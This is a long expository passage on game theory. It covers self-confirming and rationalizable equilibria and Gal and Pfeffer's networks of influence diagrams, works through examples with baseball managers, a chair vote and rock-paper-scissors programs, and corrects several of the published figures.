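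That last condition matters when many people take each role. Suppose many As each decide whether to start a venture with one of many Cs, with no B involved, and every C would help. As who start the venture gain 1 and start it again, while As who expect C to block stay out and so never learn that C would help. If all the As knew what the Cs would do, they would all start the venture, so a mixture of As who start and As who stay out is not a Nash equilibrium, even though there are only two roles. Fudenberg and Levine report that such departures from Nash equilibrium seem to occur in experiments.

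Fudenberg and Levine also made the broader claim in 1993 that a condition called consistency, together with some other conditions on beliefs, always leads to a Nash outcome. Consistency requires each player to be right about every situation that the others could bring about while that player keeps to its own strategy. In the three-player game, player 2 could give player 3 the move while player 1 continues, so player 1 would have to be right about player 3. Player 1 could also give player 3 the move first, so player 2 would have to be right as well. They would then agree about player 3, and one of them would give player 3 the move. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to the claim and proves the result under a stricter condition, but the conclusion about observed deviators still holds.

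### The cost of finding out

Players could settle their disagreement by occasionally making a move that they expect to be worse. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that player 3 always plays right and a 10% chance that it always plays left. If player 1 hands over the move once, it expects 0.3 instead of 1, a loss of 0.7. But it also has a 10% chance of learning how to get 3 instead of 1 in every later round, an average gain of 0.2 per round. The experiment seems worthwhile if at least four more rounds will follow.

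That calculation leaves out player 2, who also sees what player 3 does. If player 3 plays right, player 2 learns that handing over yields 3 and will do so from then on, leaving player 1 with 0 a round instead of 1. The expected change in player 1's payoff in each later round is therefore 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. When the same three players meet every time, player 1 should not experiment, however many rounds remain.

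Most models behind self-confirming equilibrium exclude this complication by assuming a large population in which players are matched at random each round. Player 1 is then unlikely to meet the same player 2 again, and the first calculation applies if everyone in player 3's role acts alike. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, note that very patient players in such models experiment enough to rule out non-Nash outcomes. False beliefs are more likely to last among impatient players, who care less about what they might learn.

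Even if players keep experimenting, they may not try every move often enough for others to learn from it. Suppose each player who gets to move in round t experiments with probability 1/t. A player who moves in every round will never stop experimenting, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a player who moves only when somebody else experiments gets to move with probability about 1/t, and so experiments with probability about 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the player will eventually stop experimenting, and the others may never learn how best to respond to an unusual move at that point.

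### What player 3's payoffs reveal

Players in a self-confirming equilibrium learn only from the play they observe. Dekel and colleagues asked what changes if players also know one another's payoffs and expect one another to maximise them.

Player 3 always gets 0 from left, so players 1 and 2 cannot keep disagreeing about what it will choose if x and y are both positive or both negative. If both are positive, right is better for player 3 whoever handed over the move. Players 1 and 2 can both work this out, so player 2 hands over the move. If both are negative, they both expect left, and player 1 hands over the move.

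Now let x be 1 and y be −1. Player 3 wants to play right if player 1 handed over the move and left if player 2 did, but it cannot see which one did. If it assigns probability w to player 1, it expects w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 from playing right, which is positive when w is above 1/2. Player 1 can expect right because it thinks player 3 would suspect player 1, while player 2 can expect left because it thinks player 3 would suspect player 2, so both continue. They agree about player 3's payoffs and how it decides, but disagree about what it would believe. Actual play gives them no evidence about that either.

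Dekel and colleagues call the resulting concept rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium. The modeller lists one or more versions of each player and gives each version a strategy and a set of beliefs. The list must meet three conditions.

- Each version's strategy is a best response to its beliefs in every situation which that strategy does not itself prevent.
- Every version expects the course of play that actually occurs.
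- Whatever one player expects of another matches one of the other's versions, or a mixture of them.

When x is 1 and y is −1, the list can include one version of player 3 that would play right and another that would play left. When x and y have the same sign, all versions on the list would make the same move.

The concept does not require players to keep trusting their information about payoffs after a surprise. If one player departs from the expected play, the others may conclude that this player's payoffs are not what they thought. Dekel and colleagues adopted this weaker requirement because the stronger one gives predictions that a little doubt about payoffs can overturn. They also point out that telling people each other's money payoffs in an experiment may not be enough, since subjects may suspect each other of altruism or spite.

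All of this assumes that players 1 and 2 take player 3 to be a maximiser. If player 1 thought that player 3 followed a fixed rule of playing right, the signs of x and y would not change that belief. Players 1 and 2 both continuing would still be a self-confirming equilibrium, but not a rationalizable one.

Fudenberg and Kamada also considered the information players get from knowing what the others have been able to observe. In their example, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins 1 from player 3 if their choices match and loses 1 if they do not. Player 1 can join in and receive player 2's result plus 0.1, or stay out and get 0.

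Suppose players 2 and 3 play only when player 1 joins. If player 1 always stays out, players 2 and 3 never gain experience of each other, and player 1 can reasonably fear that player 2 would misjudge player 3 and lose. Now suppose players 2 and 3 play every round, but player 1 sees their choices only if it joins. Even if player 1 always stays out, it knows that the other two have been watching each other, so if their play has settled down, each must be choosing heads half the time. Joining is then worth 0.1 a round on average, so player 1 should join.

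### When learning leaves room for different priors

Economists often represent lasting disagreement by combining Nash equilibrium with different priors. In such a model, the players know one another's strategies but disagree about the chance move that determines everyone's type. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, argue that learning rarely leads to this combination. To learn each other's strategies, players need fairly informative evidence, and that evidence will usually correct their beliefs about the chance move too.

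The 2001 draft by Dekel and colleagues includes an example with the same beliefs as the joining game. Chance picks one of two states, L or R, with equal probability. Player C sees the state and gets 1 for naming it correctly. Two other players do not see it, and each can bet on what C will name. Each gets 1 for a correct bet, 0 for a wrong bet, and 3/4 for not betting. One of them thinks L has probability 0.9, and the other thinks 0.1.

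The other two players both know that C will name the state correctly, so one bets on L and the other on R, and each expects a payoff of 0.9. This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors. But if they see what C names in each round, they will learn that C names L half the time. A bet on either state is then worth 1/2, so both switch to the safe option, which pays 3/4.

The two players could keep their different priors if they never saw C's choices or their own payoffs. But almost any other behaviour could then persist too, so the theorist would have no reason to pick out this equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues show that if players see both the actions and the chance move after every round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior. If players see less, a Nash equilibrium with different priors may be self-confirming, but usually only when many other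 outcomes are too.

Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they object to assuming that players know everyone's strategies and still disagree about chance. The objection would be weaker if players reached equilibrium by reasoning instead of experience, but Dekel and colleagues doubt that players could do the necessary computation, or agree on one equilibrium when there are several.

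### Choosing only once

Agents that meet only once have no record of play from which to correct their beliefs. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out what follows if the players' rationality is common knowledge but their conjectures may be wrong. A theorist deletes every action that is not a best response to any conjecture, then repeats this in the smaller game until no more actions can be deleted. The actions that remain are called rationalizable.

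The matrix below is part of a larger game in Brandl and Brandt's *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026). In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

1. Bottom pays the row player more than Middle in every column, so delete Middle.
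2. With Middle gone, Left pays the column player 3 in both remaining rows, more than Centre or Right. Delete Centre and Right.
3. Against Left, Top pays the row player 3 and Bottom pays 1, so delete Bottom.

Only Top and Left remain. The first step requires only that the row player is rational. The second also requires that the column player is rational and knows that the row player is rational. The third also requires that the row player knows both of these things about the column player.

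Other games leave more room for disagreement. Suppose C chooses whether to travel by the coast, valley or mountain road. At the same time, A and B each choose whether to open a stall on one of these roads or stay at home. C's payoff is the number of stalls on its road, minus 3 if it takes the mountain road. A or B gets 3 for staying at home. If C passes a stall, its owner gets 4 on the coast or valley road and 10 on the mountain road. Otherwise the owner gets nothing.

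C gets at most 2 − 3 = −1 on the mountain and at least 0 elsewhere, so we can delete the mountain for C. A mountain stall would then earn nothing, so we can delete it for A and B. We can't delete anything else, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of the original 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of choices.

In one of these 18 combinations, A opens a stall on the coast and B opens one in the valley. A must be at least 75% sure that C will take the coast road, and B at least 75% sure that C will take the valley road, so no Nash equilibrium gives this combination a positive probability. But both choices are rationalizable, because A can think that C expects both stalls on the coast, while B can think that C expects both in the valley. Whichever road C takes, one of them gets 4 and the other gets 0, when both could have had 3 by staying at home.

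Rationalizability therefore allows A and B to disagree about C while excluding 30 of the 48 combinations. This partly answers the objection from the last section that free priors can explain anything. How much rationalizability excludes depends on the payoffs, and in Hédoin's game of yielding and fighting it excludes nothing.

It also rules out disagreement about whether C maximises, because C's rationality is common knowledge. If A thought that C followed a fixed rule of always taking the mountain, A would open a mountain stall and expect 10. In the original joining game, if C's payoffs and rationality were common knowledge, A would know that C was going to block and would stay out. The original disagreement is only possible if the model includes the rule-following type of C.

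### Equilibrium without knowing that others are rational

Brandl and Brandt assume less about what two players know of each other. They consider every game that can be made by removing actions from the original, and ask which actions are plausible in each. They replace common knowledge of rationality with a condition they call inheritance, which means that removing implausible actions leaves the plausible ones plausible. The players must share this understanding, but neither needs to know that the other is rational.

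If every plausible action must also be a best response to some conjecture, which may differ between actions, then only rationalizable actions can be plausible. Brandl and Brandt strengthen this rationality condition by requiring all of a player's plausible actions to be best responses to the same conjecture. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exactly one solution meets both conditions. In that solution, the plausible actions are those that the players use with positive probability in the unique Nash equilibrium. The result does not determine how often they use each action, and it excludes no actions in matching pennies, where the equilibrium uses all of them.

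In games that are not zero-sum, there may be several solutions or none. For example, suppose we add a fourth row to the matrix above, with payoffs of (4, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 0). Elimination leaves Top and Left if we remove this new row, and Middle and Centre if we remove Bottom instead. Inheritance then requires Left and Centre both to be plausible when the row player has only Top and Middle. Under a single conjecture, both can be best responses only if they give the same payoff, which happens when Top has probability 2/5. Each then gives 6/5, but Right gives 7/5, so neither is a best response. No solution therefore meets both conditions, even though the full game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

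Brandl and Brandt's results cover only two players. Neither player needs to know that the other is rational, but the two must still share a view of which actions stay plausible as other actions drop out.

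## Two baseball managers: networks of influence diagrams

Strangers in an online auction, or programs built by different companies, may not even agree on which actions are plausible. Gal and Pfeffer designed networks of influence diagrams for such settings, where participants may use rules of thumb, hold wrong beliefs about each other or fail to carry out their best plan. A network contains a separate diagram for each way of seeing the game and records which diagram each agent thinks the others are using.

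*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* uses one Bayesian network to represent every agent's beliefs. In its main example, an analyst can ask whether Iraq believes there is at least a 30% chance that building a certain missile would make the United States at least 90% sure that Iraq had acquired anthrax. One network is enough to answer this because the two countries share a prior and differ only in what they have observed. The method also allows only one agent to act. Gal and Pfeffer set out to remove both this limit and the need for a shared prior.

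### Blocks and Mod nodes

The running example has two baseball managers, Alice and Bob. Alice's team is batting and has a runner on base. She can tell the runner to steal, which means running for the next base during the pitch. Bob can call a pitch-out, a deliberately wide throw that makes it easier to get the runner out but wastes a pitch. They choose at the same time, and both know which team is leading. A stealing runner is out with probability 0.8 if Bob pitches out and 0.6 if he does not.

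Bob's payoffs are the negative of Alice's. When Alice leads, her payoff is 110 for a successful steal, −60 for an out after a pitch-out, and −80 for any other out. Stealing against a pitch-out therefore has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26. The same calculation for the other cases gives Alice these expected payoffs.

| | Bob pitches out | Bob does not pitch out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leads and steals | −26 | −4 |
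| Alice leads and holds | 10 | 0 |
| Bob leads and Alice steals | −50 | −16 |
| Bob leads and Alice holds | 20 | 0 |

Now suppose that experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Managers feel pressure to follow this advice, because they can then blame the experts if things go wrong. Each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will follow the advice and a 30% chance that the other will choose a best response. In fact, both intend to choose a best response.

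The network for this situation has three blocks. A block is one mental model of the game, drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID).

- In the Top-level block, which here represents reality, both choices are rectangles, so both managers are free to decide.
- In block S, an oval that always gives "steal" replaces Alice's rectangle.
- In block P, an oval that always gives "pitch out" replaces Bob's rectangle.

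A Mod node connects the blocks. It is an oval whose possible values are blocks, and it gives one agent's probabilities for which block the owner of a decision uses to make it. Mod[Bob, Steal] represents Bob's beliefs about how Alice decides whether to steal, with probability 0.7 on S and 0.3 on Top-level. Mod[Alice, PitchOut] likewise has 0.7 on P and 0.3 on Top-level. In a block that a Mod node points to, an oval for the choice means the agent expects the other to follow a fixed rule, and a rectangle means the agent expects the other to solve the block and play the solution.

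Agents also have Mod nodes for their own decisions. In this example, those nodes assign probability 1 to Top-level because both managers are certain that they will think for themselves.

### From a network to a single diagram

Gal and Pfeffer solve a network by converting it into one large MAID.

1. Copy every block. Something that comes before the decisions, such as which team leads, needs only one copy per block. Something that follows a decision, such as whether the runner is out, needs a copy for each agent, because agents may expect different decisions.
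2. For each decision, add a rectangle for the owner's best response, with information links from whatever the owner knows.
3. For each decision, add an oval for each agent, which gives the choice that this agent expects. The owner's oval gives the choice it actually makes.
4. Use the Mod nodes as switches. When Mod[Bob, Steal] has the value S, Bob's oval for Alice's choice copies the oval in S. When it has the value Top-level, Bob's oval copies what Alice actually does there.

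The separate copies serve the same purpose as the two copies of C's oval in the joining game, except that the network also shows whose belief each copy represents. Gal and Pfeffer admit that even the baseball network converts to a MAID that is hard to understand, which is one of their reasons for drawing the network instead. The size of the MAID is at most the product of the size of a block, the number of blocks and the number of agents, and existing MAID algorithms can solve it.

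Blocks may refer to each other in a circle. For example, Bob's block may model Alice as using a second block, which may in turn model Bob as using the first. Gal and Pfeffer prove that the resulting MAID still has no cycles, as long as no agent models its own decision in a circle.

### What an agent should do and what it does

An equilibrium of a network assigns two strategies to each decision in each block. The best response strategy is what the owner should do, given its beliefs about what everyone else will do. The actually played strategy is what the owner does. The two can differ if the owner's Mod node for its own decision points to another block.

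Suppose this Mod node does not depend on anything else in the game. Write m(L) for the probability it gives to block L, θ for a best response strategy and φ for an actually played one. In block K,

φ(K) = m(K) × θ(K) + the sum of m(L) × φ(L) over all other blocks L.

If m(K) is 1, the two strategies are the same. Other agents respond to φ rather than θ, because their payoffs depend on what the owner does. In the joining game, if C does follow its published rule, its best response is to block, but the strategy it actually plays is to help.

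Agents can also use the distinction to plan around their own mistakes. In another of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to expand production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but once the company has advertised, it will believe the probability is 0.9. A block called Bias contains this inflated figure, and if the company has advertised, its Mod node for the production decision points to Bias. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that the company should not advertise, although an unbiased company would advertise.

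The article's payoffs do not support this conclusion. After advertising, expanding is worth 28 on average and not expanding is worth 23, so the bias leads the company to make the right choice. The example works if overproduction is more expensive. Suppose a company that advertises and expands loses 120 when sales are low, instead of the 70 in the article. Expanding after advertising is then worth 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 120 = 13, so the best response is not to expand. But the company believes the probability of high sales is 0.9, so it expects 51 from expanding and 41 from not expanding, and it will expand. A company that foresees this overconfidence therefore does not advertise, because it can get 15 by neither advertising nor expanding. If it could trust itself not to expand, it would advertise and get 23.

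### What the experts' advice changes

The table below compares the solutions Gal and Pfeffer published with those that follow from their payoffs. Each number is the probability of a steal or a pitch-out, and the baseline is the game without experts.

| | Steal, Alice leads | Pitch-out, Alice leads | Steal, Bob leads | Pitch-out, Bob leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as printed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
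| With experts, as printed | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline, from the payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With experts, from the payoffs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gal and Pfeffer write that Alice is considerably less likely to steal once she suspects that Bob may follow the experts, and that Bob's case is similar. The printed numbers are consistent with this when Bob leads, but when Alice leads, her probability of stealing rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and Bob's probability of pitching out rises from 0.3 to 0.47. The statement is true only as an average over who is leading. In their table, Alice leads 4 times for every 3 that Bob leads, so her average probability of stealing falls from 0.46 to 0.32.

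The 0.56 also conflicts with the printed baseline. When both players randomise in the equilibrium of a game like this, each one's probabilities make the other indifferent. The baseline figures for when Alice leads therefore imply that she will steal only if the chance of a pitch-out is at most 0.3, and that Bob will pitch out only if the chance of a steal is at least 0.2. With the experts involved, each manager thinks there is at least a 0.7 chance that the other will do as advised, so Alice should never steal and Bob should always pitch out. The same reasoning does produce the printed zeros for when Bob leads. Alice's limit is then 0.5, so she holds. Bob expects a steal with probability 0.7, which is below his limit of 0.8, so he does not pitch out.

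The baseline does not follow from the payoffs. Whatever Bob does, stealing is worse for Alice than holding, so she should never steal and Bob should not call a pitch-out. A misprint in the probability that a runner is out without a pitch-out might explain this. Changing that probability from 0.6 to 0.5 gives 0.20 and 0.29 when Alice leads, close to the printed 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.27 and 0.07 when Bob leads, far from the printed 0.8 and 0.5.

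Whichever of these figures we use, the experts have the same effect when Alice leads: she never steals and Bob always pitches out. From the original payoffs, Bob expects 0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2 from a pitch-out and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from an ordinary pitch. He actually loses 10, because he wrongly thinks that Alice will probably follow the experts and steal, but she holds. Alice also wrongly thinks that Bob will probably follow the experts, but this does her no harm, because she is sure that he will pitch out whether he follows them or chooses a best response.

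No Nash equilibrium of the baseline game includes this combination. If Bob knew that Alice was going to hold, he would save the pitch.

### A fast runner or a slow one

Gal and Pfeffer also consider managers who may disagree about how fast the runner is. As before, a slow runner is out with probability 0.8 after a pitch-out and 0.6 otherwise. For a fast runner, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Bob believes that the runner is slow, but he is 80% sure that Alice thinks the runner is fast.

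The network has two blocks that differ only in the oval for the runner's speed, which is "slow" in Top-level and "fast" in block L. Mod[Bob, Steal] gives L probability 0.8 and Top-level probability 0.2. All other Mod nodes in Top-level point to Top-level, so Alice knows that the runner is slow, and Bob is probably wrong about her.

In block L, when Alice leads, stealing is worth 0.4 × (−60) + 0.6 × 110 = 42 if Bob pitches out and 72 if he doesn't, while holding is worth 10 and 0 respectively. Alice therefore steals in L whatever Bob does, and Bob pitches out to limit the damage. In Top-level, stealing is worth −26 or −4, so she holds.

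In Top-level, Bob expects a steal with probability 0.8 and expects the runner to be slow. A pitch-out is therefore worth 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 to him, and an ordinary pitch is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so he should pitch out. Gal and Pfeffer say that he does not, since a slow runner will probably be out anyway. But in their tables a pitch-out raises the probability of an out from 0.6 to 0.8, and for Bob that gain outweighs the loss from a wasted pitch.

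| What the managers believe | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both openly agree that the runner is slow | Holds | Does not pitch out |
| Both openly agree that the runner is fast | Steals | Pitches out |
| Both think the runner is slow, but Bob is 80% sure that Alice thinks the runner is fast | Holds | Pitches out |

When Alice leads, Bob pitches out if he is more than 31% sure that she thinks the runner is fast. When Bob leads, the threshold is 37%. If the managers shared an estimate of the runner's speed, the combination in the last row could not occur in equilibrium, because pitching out can only lose against a manager who is certain to hold. An observer who saw Bob pitch out would learn nothing about how fast he thinks the runner is.

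In a variation, Bob is certain that Alice uses block L, and in L, Alice is certain that Bob uses Top-level. Bob thinks the runner is slow, thinks that Alice thinks the runner is fast, thinks that Alice thinks that he thinks the runner is slow, and so on. Two blocks that point to each other represent this infinite hierarchy. This case is easy to solve because a fast runner makes stealing worthwhile whatever Bob does, so Alice steals in L and Bob pitches out in Top-level. The article gives a solution in which nobody steals or pitches out in either block, which again contradicts the article's own payoffs.

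### Two opinions of a third agent

Gal and Pfeffer say their networks can represent two agents who disagree about how a third behaves, but give no worked example of this. In the joining game, A and B decide whether to enter a venture that C then helps or obstructs. Modelling this game takes three blocks.

- Top-level contains the real game, with the original payoffs.
- In Rule, C's choice is an oval that always gives "help".
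- In Maximise, C's choice is a rectangle, and A's and B's choices are ovals that always give "join".

Three Mod nodes in Top-level concern C's choice.

| Mod node for C's choice | Rule | Maximise |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B's | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C's own, if C follows its rule | 1 | 0 |
| C's own, if C maximises | 0 | 1 |

All other Mod nodes in Top-level point to Top-level. A and B therefore predict each other correctly, and each knows that the other disagrees about C.

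We can now solve the network.

1. In Rule, C helps.
2. In Maximise, C blocks.
3. A's oval for C's choice gives "help" a probability of 0.9, and B's gives it 0.1.
4. If B joins with probability q, A expects 0.7q from joining. B's calculation is the same with the roles swapped. In one equilibrium both join. In the other both stay out, since joining alone changes nothing, but either would switch to joining if there were any chance that the other might join.
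5. When both join, C's own Mod node determines which of them gains.

The ovals for A and B in Maximise ensure that C gets to move. If A and B could stay out in that block, C's choice might be off-path, and Nash equilibrium would not require C to choose well.

A Mod node that points to a block copies what the owner actually plays there. If Maximise were left out and B's Mod node pointed to C's rectangle in Top-level, B's oval would copy "help" whenever C really followed its rule, and B would become certain that C was going to help. The disagreement would disappear from the model exactly when B was wrong. A modeller therefore has to keep a belief that may be false in a separate block from reality.

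Blocks also distinguish the three versions of the joining game, in which A expects help because of a hidden subsidy, a feared fine or a fixed rule. In the first two, C's choice is a rectangle, with the subsidy among C's payoffs in one and the fine among C's beliefs in the other. In the third, C's choice is an oval, so this is the only version in which C ignores an offer of payment for blocking.

A Mod node is an ordinary oval, so it can depend on other ovals, which lets one agent treat the decisions of two others as correlated. In Gal and Pfeffer's example, three people vote for one of themselves as chair, and the incumbent stays if each gets one vote. Staying is worth 2 to her, and voting for someone else who wins is worth 1. She assigns probability 0.3 to the other two, Bob and Carol, having agreed to elect Bob, 0.5 to their having agreed to elect Carol, and 0.2 to their having no agreement.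 If they have agreed, there is a 10% chance that whoever promised to support the other will break the agreement. Both of her Mod nodes depend on the oval for the agreement.

Suppose Bob and Carol vote for themselves if they have no agreement. They both vote for Carol with probability 0.45, both vote for Bob with probability 0.27, and split their votes with probability 0.28. The incumbent expects 0.73 from voting for Carol and 0.56 from voting for herself, so she votes for Carol. If the modeller kept each person's voting probabilities but treated them as independent, the probability of a split would rise to 0.52. The incumbent would then expect 0.85 from voting for Carol and 1.05 from voting for herself, so she would wrongly vote for herself.

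### Whose beliefs matter to whom

A large network may contain many beliefs that do not affect a given agent's choice. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2011) show which beliefs matter using a belief graph, a graph of blocks they introduced in 2010.

Each block in a belief graph contains a version of the game and a probability distribution for each ordered pair of agents. In a given block, the distribution for the pair (A, B) gives the probabilities that A assigns to the blocks B might be using. An arrow labelled (A, B) leads from that block to each block with a positive probability.

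Beliefs can affect A's choice only if they can be reached from A's block by following arrows. The first arrow's label must begin with A. After an arrow labelled (A, B), the next arrow's label must begin with B, because in the new block A is thinking about B and so needs to know only what B believes there.

In the network for the joining game, A and B both use a block called Start. Its (A, C) arrows lead to Rule with probability 0.9 and to Maximise with probability 0.1, and its (B, C) arrows swap those probabilities. In Rule, C's only option is to help. The (A, B) and (B, A) arrows loop back to Start. C needs no arrows because it sees both choices before it moves.

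The path from A along (A, B) returns to Start and continues along (B, C). B's opinion of C therefore matters to A, even though A thinks it is wrong, because it affects whether B will join. Paths end at Maximise. Any beliefs a modeller wrote down for A or B in that block would have no effect, since nobody thinks that A or B is using it.

Now suppose that A does not know about the disagreement. To model this, we add a block called Agree, in which B gives Rule a probability of 0.9, and redirect the (A, B) arrow in Start to Agree. Suppose also that anyone who chooses to join pays a fee of 0.1, even if the venture does not go ahead. In Agree, B expects to lose 1.7 from the venture, so B stays out. A expects this and stays out to save the fee. The real B knows that A is mistaken about B's opinion, but predicts that A will stay out, so B stays out too.

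When the disagreement was open, each would have expected 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from joining if the other joined, and both could join in equilibrium. In this game, A and B enter the venture only if A knows that B disagrees about C. It is not enough for B to be confident that C will block. In the graph, A's reasoning about B starts with a single arrow, which leads to Agree, so no path from A reaches B's real beliefs about C. If B wants the venture to go ahead, it should tell A that it expects C to block.

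If there is a common prior and every combination of types has positive probability, each type assigns positive probability to every type of the other agents. The graph is then fully connected, and every belief may matter to everyone. Antos and Pfeffer point out that the graph may be sparse without a common prior. A theorist predicting one agent's choice can then ignore the blocks that no path reaches. This partly offsets the extra computation needed to find equilibria without a common prior, which Antos and Pfeffer attribute to technical difficulties such as infinite belief hierarchies.

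Antos and Pfeffer also use the graph to analyse games without computing equilibria. They look for reasoning patterns, which are ways an action can affect the utility of the agent that takes it, such as by sending a signal to another agent. They show that every decision in which the agent has a reason to deliberate has at least one such pattern. In their example, either nobody or exactly two people in an intelligence agency are working against it. Antos and Pfeffer identify who would have a reason to falsify a report, and which facts they would falsify, without needing exact payoffs. A traditional analyst would compute every equilibrium and compare it with how the staff behave. Their method does not give the probability that these people will misreport unless the analyst adds payoffs and probabilities.

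In *Beyond Common Knowledge*, Bai and Zhong later proposed a structure called a Belief Forest to draw and compress nested chains of beliefs.

### Comparison with Bayesian games

Bayesian games, which use Harsanyi's types, can represent the same situations as blocks. Gal and Pfeffer (2004) claimed that their language was strictly more expressive than Bayesian games, but in their later article they claim only that the two are equally expressive. Foxabbott and colleagues dispute a related point, whether MAIDs can in general represent agents with different beliefs about the game.

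A Bayesian game converts into a network with one block for each type of each agent. Each block contains an oval that gives its type's probabilities for every combination of the other agents' types. For each other agent, the block also contains a Mod node that takes that agent's type from the oval and points to the block for that type. The network's size grows only linearly with the size of the Bayesian game.

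Converting a network of influence diagrams into a Bayesian game can produce an enormous game. Gal and Pfeffer turn the network into a MAID, the MAID into a game tree, and the tree into a table with an entry for every combination of complete strategies. This table is a Bayesian game in which each agent has one type. In the worst case, the size of the tree is exponential in the number of things agents observe before they decide, and the size of the table is exponential in the size of the tree. Gal and Pfeffer call this a brute-force method and say that more compact conversions may exist.

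A Bayesian game written out in full can be large, because each type needs a joint distribution over the types of all the other agents. With ten agents of two types each, the other nine agents have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of types. Each type's beliefs therefore require 511 numbers, and the 20 types together require 10,220. If each type's beliefs about the other nine agents are independent, a network needs only nine numbers per block, or 180 in total. The reduction is smaller if the beliefs are correlated, as the incumbent's beliefs about Bob and Carol were.

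Kojevnikov and Song (2025) prove in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* that Bayesian games without a common prior have equilibria under broad conditions. But every type plays a best response in a Bayesian equilibrium, so a rule-following C would need payoffs that make its rule optimal. A network can keep C's real payoffs and represent the rule as what C actually plays.

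Gal and Pfeffer object to types mainly because a type combines things that a modeller may want to keep apart. In poker, a player's type includes both her cards and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. In a network, the cards are information she has when she decides, and the opinion belongs to a block.

Like Myerson's conversion, types can hide whether agents differ in their beliefs or their preferences. In the runner example, a Bayesian game could have one type of Alice who gets 72 from stealing against an ordinary pitch and another who gets −4. A reader can't tell from these payoffs whether the first Alice thinks the runner is fast or just enjoys stealing. The network has the same payoffs in both blocks but a different oval for the runner's speed, so it predicts that this Alice would stop stealing if she saw the runner timed and found to be slow.

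Games of awareness, developed for agents that may not know about some of the available moves, also let agents have separate models of the game. Gal and Pfeffer note that these games need an analyst whose description counts as reality, that every agent plays a best response, and that each model is a full game tree, which may be exponentially larger than a MAID.

A network still requires the modeller to list every block that any agent might attribute to another. If C decided by tossing a coin, A and B would both be wrong about C's procedure, and no probabilities on Rule and Maximise could describe it correctly. The modeller must also supply the probabilities in the Mod nodes. Gal and Pfeffer chose them by hand in the baseball examples. When two agents meet repeatedly, a program can instead estimate them from past moves, as Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors program does.

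## Rock-paper-scissors programs that guess each other's level of reasoning

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Every move is equally likely to win, lose or tie against a player who does this, so both players have an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does.

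An equilibrium player doesn't need to know how its opponent decides, but it also cannot profit from a weak opponent. Darse Billings, who organised the first tournament for rock-paper-scissors programs in 1999, refused to accept a purely random entry and pointed out that it was sure to finish in the middle of the pack (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*).

To win more than it loses, a program has to depart from equilibrium in the right direction. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, a program that always plays paper gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But an opponent that predicts this will switch to scissors and win every round. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if two programs both expect to gain, at least one of them is wrong about the other.

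### A ladder of best responses

Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the 1999 rock-paper-scissors tournament and came third in the next, in July 2000, according to the International Computer Games Association. It allowed for several kinds of opponent, including one that played at random, one that tried to learn Iocaine Powder's pattern, and one designed to counter that kind of learning. Gal and Pfeffer built a network of influence diagrams based on the same idea.

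The program plays as Bob against an opponent called Alice. It starts with a predictor, P, which uses both players' past moves to estimate the probability of each possible next move. If P predicts rock for Alice, the simplest Alice plays rock, and each later step in the reasoning is a best response to the one before.

| Step | Player | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice follows P | Rock |
| 1 | Bob responds to step 0 | Paper |
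| 2 | Alice responds to step 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Bob responds to step 2 | Rock |
| 4 | Alice responds to step 3 | Paper |
| 5 | Bob responds to step 4 | Scissors |
| 6 | Alice responds to step 5 | Rock |

Three best responses in a row always lead back to the same move. Alice plays a different move at each of steps 0, 2 and 4, then plays rock again at step 6. Gal and Pfeffer therefore need only three models of Alice, for steps 0, 2 and 4. If P always predicts a definite move, Bob can't tell an Alice who reasons six steps ahead from one who follows P, but he doesn't need to, because the same reply beats both.

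When P is uncertain, the move that beats the most likely one may not be the best response. If P gives rock 40%, scissors 35% and paper 25%, Bob expects 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 from rock and 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 from paper. He plays rock, and the cycle continues from there.

### Learning which step the opponent is on

Each of the three models of Alice is a block in the network, and a Mod node holds Bob's probabilities for them. Suppose P is certain of rock, and Bob assigns probability 0.4 to step 0, 0.4 to step 2 and 0.2 to step 4. He then expects Alice to play rock with probability 0.4, scissors with probability 0.4 and paper with probability 0.2. His expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for rock, 0 for paper and −0.2 for scissors, so he plays rock.

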